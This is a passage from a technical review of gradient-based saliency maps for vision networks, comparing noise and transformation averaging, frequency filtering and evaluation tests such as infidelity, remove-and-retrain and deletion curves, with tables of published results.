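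The pattern fits the account of the patch projection. Small overlapping filters soften the patch borders inside the network, and transformation averaging softens them afterwards in the map, so a network with a stem should gain less from averaging. However, gradient times input gets almost the same grid score with and without the stem. If patch borders were the main difference between the networks, gradient times input should also score better with the stem, unless fluctuations in the attention weights and gates hide the improvement. The two networks were also trained separately and may use the photographs differently.

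### How much each step contributes

DAVE holds the attention weights and gates fixed, averages over moved copies of the image, and averages over noise. For the standard ViTs, the preprint and the slides illustrate the effect of these steps with pictures but do not score each step separately. The grid scores of 60.19 on ViT-B and 63.52 on DeiT-B therefore measure the whole procedure, and the full gain over gradient times input cannot be attributed to transformation averaging alone.

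The B-cos results allow a rough division. Gradient times input uses the full derivative, including the operator variation that DAVE discards. The built-in explanation leaves it out too, and the slides compare DAVE's modified backward pass to the one that B-cos networks use. DAVE then adds the averaging. The differences between these three rows of the table approximate the contributions:

- Without a stem, dropping operator variation adds 23.96 points to the grid score and averaging adds 4.33.
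- With a stem, dropping operator variation adds 32.28 points and averaging adds 0.77.

On the grid test, averaging accounts for about 15 per cent of the total gain without a stem and 2 per cent with one. It contributes a larger share on the box score, where it adds 9.14 points without a stem and 4.02 with one, while dropping operator variation adds 4.12 and 8.89 respectively. Averaging seems to help mostly by moving mass from the background onto the object, and much less by distinguishing between classes.

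These proportions may not hold for standard ViTs. B-cos training is designed to make the effective transformation informative, so isolating it should help B-cos models more. The division also treats moving the image and adding noise as a single step. A small gain from averaging would at least be consistent with the gain of about one point in *Playing the Network Backward*.

To settle the question for standard ViTs, researchers would need to score both the full gradient and the effective transformation on the same composites, each with no averaging, with noise only, with movement only and with both. They would need all eight combinations because how much each change appears to help can depend on which is made first. For example, if operator variation produces most of the speckle, averaging will appear to help the full gradient, which includes that term, much more than the effective transformation,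 which leaves it out.

### Deleting the least important pixels

Wróbel and colleagues also ran a deletion test on ViT-B, DeiT-B, DeiT III-B and the B-cos ViT. They ranked the pixels by their scores, set them to zero from least to most important, and tracked the probability of the target class. If the low-ranked pixels are unimportant, the probability should stay high as they are removed, so a flatter curve is better.

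DAVE's curves were the flattest on ViT-B and DeiT III-B and among the flattest elsewhere. On the B-cos network, DAVE was competitive with the built-in explanation. Wróbel and colleagues publish the curves without a table of the areas under them, so the size of the differences is less clear than their direction.

Deleting the least important pixels first mainly tests sufficiency, meaning whether the top-ranked pixels are enough for the prediction. Deleting the most important pixels first would test whether the prediction depends on them. A map can do well on one test and badly on the other.

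The patches give smooth maps another advantage. Suppose 20 per cent of the pixels remain. If they form one compact region, roughly 39 of the 196 patches survive almost intact. If they are scattered evenly, every patch keeps only about 51 of its 256 pixels, so the network receives no intact patches. A smooth map could therefore have a flatter curve than a speckled one even if both gave each patch the same total score.

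In both cases, the network receives an image unlike any photograph it was trained on. The probability may fall because an important feature has gone, or because the blanked pixels disrupt the network. *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, 2023) avoids blank pixels by removing tokens after the projection and position encoding, so the transformer receives fewer tokens, all from real patches. This is a cleaner way to perturb a ViT, but it can only remove whole patches, so it cannot test the pixel-level detail that DAVE is meant to provide.

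Researchers can also design a map to do well on such tests. Walker's *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* orders the patches and then chooses their values to improve the quality metrics directly. On three ViTs, it beat seven existing methods by an average of 12 per cent across 12 metrics. Such a map may still contain real information, because the deletion score it was optimised for depends on how the model responds to missing patches. But a good score mainly confirms that the optimisation worked, and is not independent evidence that the map is faithful.

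### Consistency and sensitivity

*COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) proposes a score for whether a saliency map stays the same when altering the image leaves the model's answer unchanged. Localisation and deletion scores do not measure this. The proposed score also requires the map to change when the answer changes. Daroya, Sun and Maji flipped, rotated or shifted images, or changed their contrast, colour or sharpness, and they had trained the models on the same kinds of alterations. If they had flipped, rotated or shifted an image, they reversed that movement in its map before comparing it with the original map.

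Consistency is the average similarity of the two maps in cases where the prediction stayed the same. Sensitivity is their average dissimilarity in cases where the prediction changed, either because of the alteration or because an earlier training stage of the model gave a different answer. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

A method that returned the same uniform map for every image would have a consistency close to 1 and a sensitivity close to 0, so its COSE would be close to 0. A method with values of 0.8 and 0.5 would score 0.62.

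In Daroya and colleagues' comparison of seven methods, SmoothGrad ranked fifth, averaging 57.94 per cent across five datasets and several convolutional networks and transformers. Grad-CAM ranked first with 64.66 per cent. The comparison did not include the plain gradient, so it cannot show whether noise averaging helped. SmoothGrad did better on transformers, with its five published scores averaging 61.3 per cent on ViT-B/16 and 53.7 per cent on ResNet50.

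Daroya and colleagues suggest that transformers are easier to explain because self-attention gives them a view of the whole image. Another possibility is that their maps are less stable. Transformers had higher sensitivity for every method, and a map that changes with the slightest disturbance will also change when the prediction does. The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues supports this concern. They measured max-sensitivity, the largest change in a map under a few small alterations of the image. SmoothGrad scored 0.70 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.24 on ResNet-50.

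Transformation averaging would make saliency maps almost automatically consistent under flips, shifts and rotations, so sensitivity and the changes in colour and contrast would be the more informative parts of COSE.

### Noise averaging in the August 2026 benchmark

The benchmark does not include DAVE, but it compares SmoothGrad directly with the plain gradient. On ViT-B/16, noise averaging helped on all three of these measures:

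- The brightest pixel fell inside the object's box for 85 per cent of images instead of 65, where random pixels hit it about 60 per cent of the time.
- The share of the map's mass inside the object's outline rose from 0.30 to 0.40.
- Max-sensitivity fell from 2.69 to 0.70.

SmoothGrad had the best average rank on the brightest-pixel test, and its advantage over the plain gradient was statistically significant across the eight networks.

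These gains look much larger than those in Wróbel and colleagues' table, where SmoothGrad raises the box score on ViT-B by less than a point. The brightest-pixel test depends on a single pixel, so removing a few extreme values in the background can turn a miss into a hit even if the rest of the map barely changes. This sensitivity cannot explain the increase in mass inside the outline. Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values, while Wróbel and colleagues counted only positive values, and their noise settings may also have differed. It is unclear which of these matters most.

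VarGrad is a further reason for caution about localisation. Measured by mass inside the outline, it matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks, although it does not measure how strongly the model's score responds to a pixel. It was also extremely unstable on some transformers, with an average max-sensitivity of 16.4 on ViT-B/16 and 73.5 on Swin-B, though a few images with extreme values dominate such averages. Even so, a map can highlight the object without being a stable measure of the model's response.

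Better localisation can coincide with a worse faithfulness score. Nishankar and colleagues used the faithfulness estimate, which measures how well a map's scores agree with the change in the model's output when groups of pixel values are hidden. On PVT-v2, noise averaging raised the brightest-pixel score from 0.62 to 0.92 but reduced the faithfulness estimate from 0.228 to −0.269. On MaxViT-S, the brightest-pixel score rose from 0.58 to 0.70 while the faithfulness estimate fell from 0.307 to −0.328. ViT-B/16 showed no such reversal, and both its faithfulness values were slightly negative. Across all the networks, the differences between methods on this measure narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, so the reversals are only tentative evidence.

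## Whether smoothing raises or lowers faithfulness: perturbation and retraining tests

Older tests, mostly on convolutional networks, give even more conflicting results than the August 2026 benchmark on whether smoothing makes a map more faithful. The tests differ in how they alter the image and in which network they then run on it.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat a map as a set of predictions. Let I be an alteration that the tester subtracts from the image x. If the map Φ(x) is right, multiplying each pixel's alteration by its value in the map and adding up the results, written I·Φ(x), should give the fall in the score. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

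infidelity = average over I of (I·Φ(x) − [S(x) − S(x − I)])²

The result depends on how the tester alters the input. Yeh and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is optimal when the test changes one pixel at a time by a vanishingly small amount. For larger changes, another map can be better.

Their toy example has two inputs, a and b. At (20, 11.9) the score is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so b seems irrelevant. At (20, 12.1) the gradient is (0, 1). Averaging gradients over a very wide neighbourhood gives about (0.5, 0.5). Raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the score to 18. The averaged gradient correctly predicts this rise of 2 (4 × 0.5), while the raw gradient predicts no change. But if b rises only to 11.95, the score stays at 16, as the raw gradient predicts, and the averaged gradient wrongly predicts a rise of 0.025.

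Yeh and colleagues also prove a general bound. The smoothed map at x is a weighted average of the maps at neighbouring images, and

infidelity of the smoothed map ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the neighbours' own maps

Both constants describe what happens when someone uses a neighbour's map to predict score changes at x itself:

- C₂ is the square of the average error divided by the average squared error. If half the neighbours' maps predict 1 too much and half predict 1 too little, C₂ is 0. If they all make the same error, C₂ is 1 and averaging gains nothing.
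- C₁ measures how much the true score change varies between x and its neighbours, relative to the same average squared error. It is small when the model responds to an alteration in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood while the maps make large errors.

The bound therefore guarantees an improvement on the neighbours' average only if C₂ is below 1 − 2√C₁. With C₁ = 0.01, C₂ must be below 0.8, and with C₁ = 0.16, it must be below 0.2. The paper allows C₁ up to 1/√2, or about 0.71, but the denominator reaches zero at C₁ = 0.25, and the bound is meaningless at and above that value. The bound also uses the average infidelity around the image rather than the infidelity at the image itself, though Yeh and colleagues expect the two to be close.

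To test whether trained networks benefit from smoothing, Yeh and colleagues averaged each map over 200 noisy copies of the image, using 50 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNet. Lower values are better.

| Dataset and map | Without averaging | With SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| MNIST, gradient times input | 2.38 | 1.89 |
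| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Infidelity fell by 55 per cent in the first row but by only 4 per cent on ImageNet, where rounding or the choice of 50 images could account for the drop. The test for the first row also made a very large change, replacing the whole digit with a noisy black image, while the tests for the other rows blacked out squares. A map that Yeh and colleagues built to minimise infidelity scored 0.04 on ImageNet, so averaging closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the unaveraged map and that one.

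Averaging had a much larger effect on stability. On ImageNet it cut max-sensitivity from 1.16 to 0.59, while infidelity barely changed. Yeh and colleagues warn that a constant map would be perfectly stable and explain nothing. When they widened the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, the maps became steadily more stable, but infidelity first fell and then rose. A user who chose the noise level by stability alone would therefore smooth too much.

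Researchers still report infidelity scores, as in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025). That paper takes SmoothGrad's success as a hint that useful directions show up more clearly in local averages than in the gradient at a single point. However, SmoothGrad is optimal by this measure when the test perturbs the image with the same Gaussian noise that SmoothGrad uses, so a good score partly reflects the choice of perturbation.

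### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, came to a much less favourable view of SmoothGrad. Their test, which they call ROAR, has four steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with the mean colour.
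3. Train a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest should cause a large fall in accuracy, even after the network is retrained. Retraining takes a lot of computation, but Hooker and colleagues give a strong reason for it. When they removed a random 90 per cent of the pixels from ImageNet images, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, while a retrained network still reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the original network's loss in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

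They also checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that deliberately put those four last. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 uninformative features had been removed. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which would have made the worst possible ranking look good.

The main experiment averaged 15 noisy copies per map. The table gives accuracy after removing the top 90 per cent on Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (dishes). Lower accuracy is better.

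| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Plain gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 |

SmoothGrad did worse than the single gradient, and both did worse than random pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than either. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, where the scores (lower is better) were 63.53 for random pixels, 66.75 for the single gradient, 11.09 for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.41 for VarGrad. SmoothGrad improved Guided Backpropagation from 59.76 to 47.71 on Birdsnap, but not enough to beat random removal.

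This is probably partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked the unsquared maps by signed value, so removing the top 90 per cent leaves the pixels with the most negative derivatives. The score also responds strongly to those pixels, and many of them may lie on the bird.

A companion test, which kept the top 10 per cent of pixels and removed the rest, supports this reading. Accuracy on Birdsnap was 64.64 per cent with SmoothGrad's pixels, 57.51 with the plain gradient's and 37.24 with random ones. The most positive tenth and the most negative tenth of a SmoothGrad map were each almost enough to identify the species. SmoothGrad seems to have found informative pixels but ranked many of them at the bottom because their values were negative.

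The order of the variants also reverses in the companion test, where SmoothGrad-Squared scored only 55.32 and VarGrad 55.03. Hooker and colleagues considered this test a weak way to tell methods apart, though on Birdsnap the scores for SmoothGrad and random pixels differed by 27 points.

Sign cannot be the whole explanation, because squaring a single gradient removes the sign without any averaging, and this did only slightly better than random removal. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels, but they left the reason for future work.

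### Clues in the shape of the removed region

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) later cast doubt on the retraining scores in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, pointing out that the positions of the removed pixels can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, the test greys it out, and the retrained network learns to look for the grey area. Accuracy stays high, so the map scores badly even though it marked the right pixels.

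They express this as an identity:

class information in the altered image = information in the remaining pixels + information in the mask − mask information that the altered image does not reveal

Here the mask is the record of which pixels the test removed. If filling them with a colour used for nothing else makes the removed area obvious, the last term is zero and all of the mask's information leaks. Rong and colleagues fill the gaps with values interpolated from neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to recognise. In their version, ROAD, the ranking of methods depends less on whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first, and the test does not need retraining.

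Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, raise a different objection, that the new network may use parts of the image that the original ignored. If the original recognises ships by the water, a faithful map highlights the water, and the test removes it. The new network can then learn to recognise the hull, and its high accuracy counts against the map. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the one they explain.

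*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised 2026) most directly challenges the squared and variance results. It compares two ways of choosing pixels to remove without using a model, either scattering them at random or cutting out one random rectangle. On CUB-200, another set of bird photographs, removing half the image left 71.0 per cent accuracy with scattered pixels but only 28.2 with a rectangle. At 90 per cent removal, the figures were 62.0 and 5.3. Removing pixels in a compact shape is therefore enough to produce a difference like the one between SmoothGrad and VarGrad.

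Song and colleagues then blurred finished saliency maps. In 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map or baseline and three removal rates, Gaussian blurring improved the retraining score 76 times and the ROAD score 78 times. A filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby improved the two scores 74 and 76 times, respectively. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had earlier reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its retraining score level with those of methods that produce smoother maps.

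A blur applied only to the finished map cannot add information about the model, and Song and colleagues prove that the score can improve even when the map loses all of that information. In their example, an image has two pixels, and its label equals the value of the first pixel. Which pixel the original map ranks higher depends on the model. A processing step then ranks the first pixel higher in every case. Removing that pixel always removes the information that determines the label, so the score is perfect even though the map is now the same for every model.

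Blurred maps can still be right. If speckle is random error, blurring can improve the ranking without adding information, much as averaging repeated measurements improves an estimate. The proof does not apply to SmoothGrad, which runs the model again on every noisy copy. But a better retraining score alone is no longer evidence of faithfulness, which considerably weakens the 2018 case for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

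### Filtering the gradient

FORGrad smooths across the picture directly. Muzellec and colleagues use a Fourier transform to split the gradient into waves of different frequencies, discard those above a cut-off, and convert the rest back into a map. For each network and attribution method, they choose the cut-off that maximises the insertion score minus the deletion score on 1,280 ImageNet photographs. A map does well on this measure if the class probability rises quickly as its highest-scoring pixels are added and falls quickly as they are removed.

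They then tested the filter on 1,280 other photographs. The table gives insertion minus deletion before and after filtering, and higher is better.

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.16 → 0.15 |

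Choosing the cut-off on separate images rules out simple overfitting to the test photographs, but the evaluation is still not independent because it uses the same score used to select the cut-off. The gains on the ViT are small for every method except SmoothGrad.

Before filtering, noise averaging (SmoothGrad) raised the plain gradient's score from 0.18 to 0.23 on ResNet50 and from 0.09 to 0.11 on the ViT. But when Muzellec and colleagues filled the removed areas of the ResNet50 images with random noise instead of a constant, SmoothGrad scored only 0.18, against 0.17 for the plain gradient. With this fill, filtering added only 0.03 to SmoothGrad's score but still added 0.11 to the plain gradient's.

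The filter barely changed a second metric, μFidelity, which measures how well the total importance a map assigns to random sets of pixels correlates with the drop in the model's score when each set is hidden. On ResNet50, μFidelity fell from 0.40 to 0.39 for the plain gradient and from 0.45 to 0.44 for SmoothGrad.

Muzellec and colleagues think μFidelity is biased towards fine detail. To check, they scored random maps unrelated to the model. Maps with one smooth blob scored 0.14, while maps with the same values scattered over the image scored 0.31, not far below the 0.39 of a real gradient. A filter might therefore improve a map but also remove fine detail that raises its score, leaving the score unchanged. Or the filter might not improve the kind of faithfulness that μFidelity measures.

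Smooth maps had no such advantage in insertion minus deletion, which was −0.018 for the blobs and 0.041 for the scattered values. But a randomly placed blob usually misses the object, so the control does not show whether blurring helps a map that already marks roughly the right region, which is the case that matters here.

On ResNet50, filtering the finished map raised the plain gradient's score to 0.28, the same as filtering the gradient first. Apart from its tuned cut-off, such a filter uses no information about the model, so its gain is of the kind that Song and colleagues warn about. For SmoothGrad, filtering the finished map gave 0.32 and filtering the gradients gave 0.37. Filtering and averaging signed values give the same result in either order, so the gap probably comes from taking absolute values in between, or from different cut-offs.

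Muzellec and colleagues have one argument that does not depend on ranking pixels. For a small alteration ε, the gradient predicts that the score at x + ε will be

S(x) + ε·∇S(x)

They measured the error of this Taylor approximation with filtered and unfiltered gradients. Filtering changed the error little, whereas replacing the gradient with zeros, noise or a shuffled copy increased it much more. The result held for ResNet50, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and a ViT. They concluded that the detail removed by filtering is uninformative.

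That conclusion holds only for some alterations. In the earlier four-pixel model, a strict filter turns the gradient (3, 1, 3, 1) into (2, 2, 2, 2). If every pixel becomes brighter by 0.1, both gradients correctly predict a rise of 0.8. If the change alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, the score rises by 0.4, but the filtered gradient predicts no change. A Taylor test can therefore detect fine detail in a gradient only if the alterations contain matching detail.

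### An objection to fixed filters

Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, object that FORGrad fixes its cut-off in advance for each network and method, and that its filter can only discard high frequencies. Their alternative, FAMPE, lets the user emphasise either coarse shapes or fine detail. It works as follows:

1. Split the image's frequencies into a low and a high band, with the boundary placed so that the low band holds 90 per cent of the image's energy, ignoring its average brightness.
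2. Multiply each band by its own random noise, weight the low band by α and the high band by 1 − α, and turn the result back into an image.
3. Average the gradients of the loss, the network's measure of its own error, over 20 such images.
4. Move the original image a small step towards a different prediction and repeat, ten times in all. Add up each pixel's movement multiplied by its average gradient.

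Like SmoothGrad, FAMPE averages over altered copies of the image, but it alters the image's frequencies as well as its individual pixels. Yavari and colleagues compared it with AttEXplore, a method that follows the same steps but perturbs all frequencies alike.

The best α favoured the high band on MaxViT-T (0.1) and Inception-v3 (0.4), but was higher on ResNet-50 (0.7), VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 (both 0.8). With these settings, the insertion score rose from 0.383 to 0.442 on MaxViT-T and from 0.477 to 0.503 on ViT-B/16. It rose slightly on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 and did not change on Inception-v3. With the frequency split switched off, FAMPE matched AttEXplore almost exactly, which is good evidence that the split produced the gains.

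They chose α on the same 1,000 images they used for the comparison, so the gains are somewhat optimistic. However, neighbouring values of α also beat AttEXplore on the four networks that improved. Across two localisation measures and five networks, FAMPE was significantly better in three of the ten comparisons and significantly worse in two.

An optional step picks α for each image by running a short version of the insertion test. This raised the insertion score on all five networks, but on Inception-v3 the share of the map inside the object's box fell from 0.765 to 0.757. Yavari and colleagues conclude that anyone who tunes a method on the insertion test should check it with an independent measure, advice that applies equally to FORGrad.

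FAMPE changes the frequencies of the image, while FORGrad removes frequencies from the gradient, so FAMPE's frequency results do not directly refute FORGrad. A network may depend on fine texture in a photograph and still have a gradient full of useless checkerboard patterns. But FAMPE's results do show that the importance of fine image detail varies between networks, including between the two transformers in the test. A cut-off that suits one network could therefore remove real detail from another network's maps.

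### What each test perturbs

The table brings together the direct comparisons between a single gradient map and its noise-averaged version.

| Test | Change to the image | Network tested | Single map → SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, ImageNet | Black squares | Original | 0.25 → 0.24, lower is better |
| Insertion minus deletion, ResNet50 | Pixels in order of rank | Original | 0.18 → 0.23, higher is better |
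| μFidelity, ResNet50 | Random sets of pixels | Original | 0.40 → 0.45, higher is better |
| Remove and retrain, Birdsnap | Top 90 per cent of pixels | Newly trained | 56.08 → 65.02, lower is better |

The tests run on the original network all make large changes to the image, so the fall in the score depends on the slopes along the way as well as the slope at the starting point. As Sarpong and Commey note, a feature can strongly affect the prediction and still have a gradient near zero, because the score is flat at that image. Noisy copies of the image can fall outside the flat area, so averaging in their gradients can capture the slope there, which gives averaged maps an advantage in these tests. Tests that made very small changes would favour the raw gradient.

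Retraining instead measures how much class information remains for a network that has adapted to the removal. The result depends on the dataset, the shape of the removed region and the treatment of negative values, as well as on the map's relation to the original model. SmoothGrad's poor result in 2018 is therefore weak evidence that averaging makes a map less faithful to that model.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, in general, no saliency map can meet two reasonable requirements at once for piecewise-linear models, such as ReLU networks. The map should stay the same wherever the model follows the same linear formula, and it should contain enough information to recover the model's output from the image. Even a linear model with D inputs has D weights and a constant, which is one more number than a map with D entries can hold.

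The tests also cannot fully check whether a patch grid is faithful to the model. When the infidelity test blacks out a square, the map's prediction is the sum of its values inside that square. A grid that repeats exactly every 16 pixels adds the same amount to every 16 × 16 square, wherever the square lies, so spreading the grid out evenly leaves those predictions unchanged, whether or not the model responds more strongly at patch borders. The ImageNet test used squares from 10 to 30 pixels wide, and the other sizes would detect the grid only in part. A retraining test could even penalise a correct grid, because a new network can easily recognise a photograph with thin lines missing.

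## What smoothing can hide: spectral measurements and models with known cues

To test more directly whether averaging removes something the model uses, researchers can compare the gradients of the original model and the surrogate, or study models known to rely on a particular cue, usually because the researchers planted it in the training data.

### Expected frequency and the explanation gap

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the speckle in a gradient map reflects the network itself. ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels, so a speckled map may describe them correctly. A smoothed map describes a surrogate whose properties nobody has checked, and two models that behave differently can have the same smoothed map.

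They measure speckle by a map's expected frequency. They replace each pixel's value with its rank and then, as Muzellec and colleagues did, measure how strong the map's waves are at each frequency. The expected frequency is the average of these frequencies, weighted by each one's share of the total strength. For example, a map with 80 per cent of its strength at 10 cycles per image and 20 per cent at 60 has an expected frequency of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 cycles per image.

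Mehrpanah and colleagues measure lost faithfulness with the explanation gap, the squared difference between the gradients of the original model and the surrogate, summed over the data. In the earlier four-pixel model, the raw gradient is (3, 1, 3, 1) and the shift-averaged one is (2, 2, 2, 2), so each image adds 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 to the gap. Many attribution methods have no stated surrogate, so they use a proxy, the absolute difference between the expected frequency of the plain gradient and that of the method's map.

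The table gives their SmoothGrad results, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000. The small networks are plain CNNs trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Small network, smoothed ReLU | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |
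| ViT-B/16, trained on Imagenette | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.000 |

SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by 27 per cent on the small ReLU network, about 6 per cent on ResNet50 and less than 1 per cent on the pretrained ViT. By this measure, noise averaging hides a lot in the small ReLU network and almost nothing in the ViT. Grad-CAM had the largest proxy gap on both pretrained networks, at 0.130 on ResNet50 and 0.041 on the ViT.

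### Training a smoother network

The second row of the table is the alternative that Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend, which is to smooth the network instead of the map. They replace each ReLU with SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) × ln(1 + exp(βx))

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. With β = 0.9, the slope of SoftPlus rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between about x = −2.4 and x = 2.4. The plain gradient of the SoftPlus network has an expected frequency of 0.202, well below the 0.286 that SmoothGrad achieves on the ReLU network. The plain gradient's gap is zero because there is no surrogate.

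The smoother network is less accurate, however. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training on Imagenette at a validation accuracy of 60 per cent to compare networks of similar quality. When they trained for about 200 epochs instead, the smoother networks finished with lower accuracy than the ReLU network. Retraining also produces a different model, which does not help someone who has to explain decisions the old one has already made.

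ViTs may have less to gain from this remedy, since they commonly use GELU, an activation function that is already smooth. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained one ViT with GELU and one with ReLU. Contrary to their theory, the ReLU version had the slightly lower expected frequency, 0.239 against 0.248.

### What the gap and its proxy leave out

The explanation gap measures how far a saliency map is from the plain gradient, so the plain gradient is perfectly faithful by definition. This holds even where the score is flat and the gradient is close to zero everywhere, although such a map gives almost no information about the prediction. Whether distance from the gradient makes a map worse therefore depends on what the reader wants to know.

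Another problem with the proxy is that it ignores position in the map. Moving the gradient (3, 1, 3, 1) one pixel to the right gives (1, 3, 1, 3), which is wrong at every pixel and has a gap of 16, four times that of the averaged map. Its proxy gap is zero, because shifting a pattern does not change the strength of its waves. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage, but in a photograph of two dogs, a map marking the wrong dog could have the same expected frequency as one marking the right dog.

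Results for real ViTs support this objection. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients have the same expected frequency on ViT-B/16, 0.221, but their grid scores differed by more than 5 points on the ViT-B that Wróbel and colleagues tested. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, noise averaging also moved a clearly larger share of the ViT-B/16 maps inside the object's outline. The proxy gap of 0.001 is therefore poor evidence that noise averaging leaves a ViT's maps unchanged.

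Replacing the gap with the proxy also assumes that a surrogate changes only the fast variations in the score. In the earlier example of a slow wave with a fast ripple, noise averaging reduced the gradient from 9 to 3.82, and about a quarter of that loss came from the slow wave. SmoothGrad doesn't need the proxy because its averaged map estimates the surrogate's gradient. One can subtract this map from the raw map and square the difference, after averaging enough copies to keep the random error small.

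### Faithful to a neighbourhood

A defender of averaging can reply that the smoothed map is instead faithful to the model's average behaviour around the image. Sarpong and Commey describe setting the noise level as a choice between locality and stability.

This defence works when the reader cares about how the model behaves on slightly transformed versions of the input. A doctor may want to know which parts of a scan would matter if the patient had lain slightly differently, in which case a feature that counts only at one exact position deserves little weight. But someone investigating why the model misread a particular scan needs to know how it behaved on that scan. The defence also requires the map to be labelled accurately, as "regions the model uses on average over shifts of up to 22 pixels" rather than "regions the model used here", which may be wrong.

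The consequences of each kind of error matter too. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) contrast a loan applicant with a scientist looking for new protein interactions. The applicant should not waste effort on a factor that makes no difference, whereas the scientist can discard false leads but cannot follow up a lead that the explanation left out. A person looking for shortcuts is in much the same position as the scientist, because they can test a suspicious mark in the corner only if the map shows it.

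### Optimising for a chosen mix of properties

SmoothGrad's noise level is an indirect way to make this choice. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, propose to set the balance openly. Their method searches for the maps that minimise a weighted sum:

loss = λ₁ × distance from the gradients + λ₂ × differences between the maps of different images + λ₃ × differences between neighbouring pixels

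All three terms are squared, and the second gives more weight to pairs of similar images. The user sets λ₁ for faithfulness, λ₂ for robustness and λ₃ for smoothness. A fourth term can penalise maps that mark many pixels.

Suppose one pixel has a gradient of 0 in one image and 1 in a nearly identical image, as happens on either side of a ReLU's kink. If only faithfulness counts, the best saliency values for that pixel are 0 and 1. If the squared difference between the two maps counts as much as their squared distance from the gradients, the best values are 1/3 and 2/3. As robustness gains more weight, both values approach 1/2.

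Changing SmoothGrad's noise level does not reliably move it along this scale. Tadesse and colleagues found that for a cubic function, more noise made the maps less faithful and no more robust. The gradient of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over noise with standard deviation σ gives 3x² + 3σ². The added 3σ² is the same for every map, so it moves them all away from the gradient but leaves the differences between them unchanged. For the exponential function, averaging multiplies every gradient by exp(σ²/2), or 1.65 when σ = 1. Both the error and the differences between maps grow, so the maps become less faithful and less robust.

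These are toy functions with three inputs, whereas a trained network has many rapid fluctuations that noise does suppress. Tadesse and colleagues also compared maps of a photograph for a ResNet-50. SmoothGrad could make these maps more robust but less faithful, and it did not make neighbouring pixels more alike.

Their approach still measures faithfulness mainly by distance from the gradient, so it rests on the same assumption as the explanation gap. It also doesn't establish which balance suits which task. Tadesse and colleagues cite one study in which smooth maps helped people detect a model's biases, and another as showing that more faithful explanations are essential for the same purpose.

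### Bird or frog

If we know which cue a model uses, we can check its saliency maps against that cue and don't have to choose another standard. Yeh and colleagues built images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained two classifiers on them. In the first classifier's training data, the picture always matched the caption, and the network learned to rely on the picture. For the second, they replaced 60 per cent of the pictures with pictures of another class, and the network learned to rely on the caption. The second network was right 98 per cent of the time when given only the caption and 50 per cent of the time when given only the picture.

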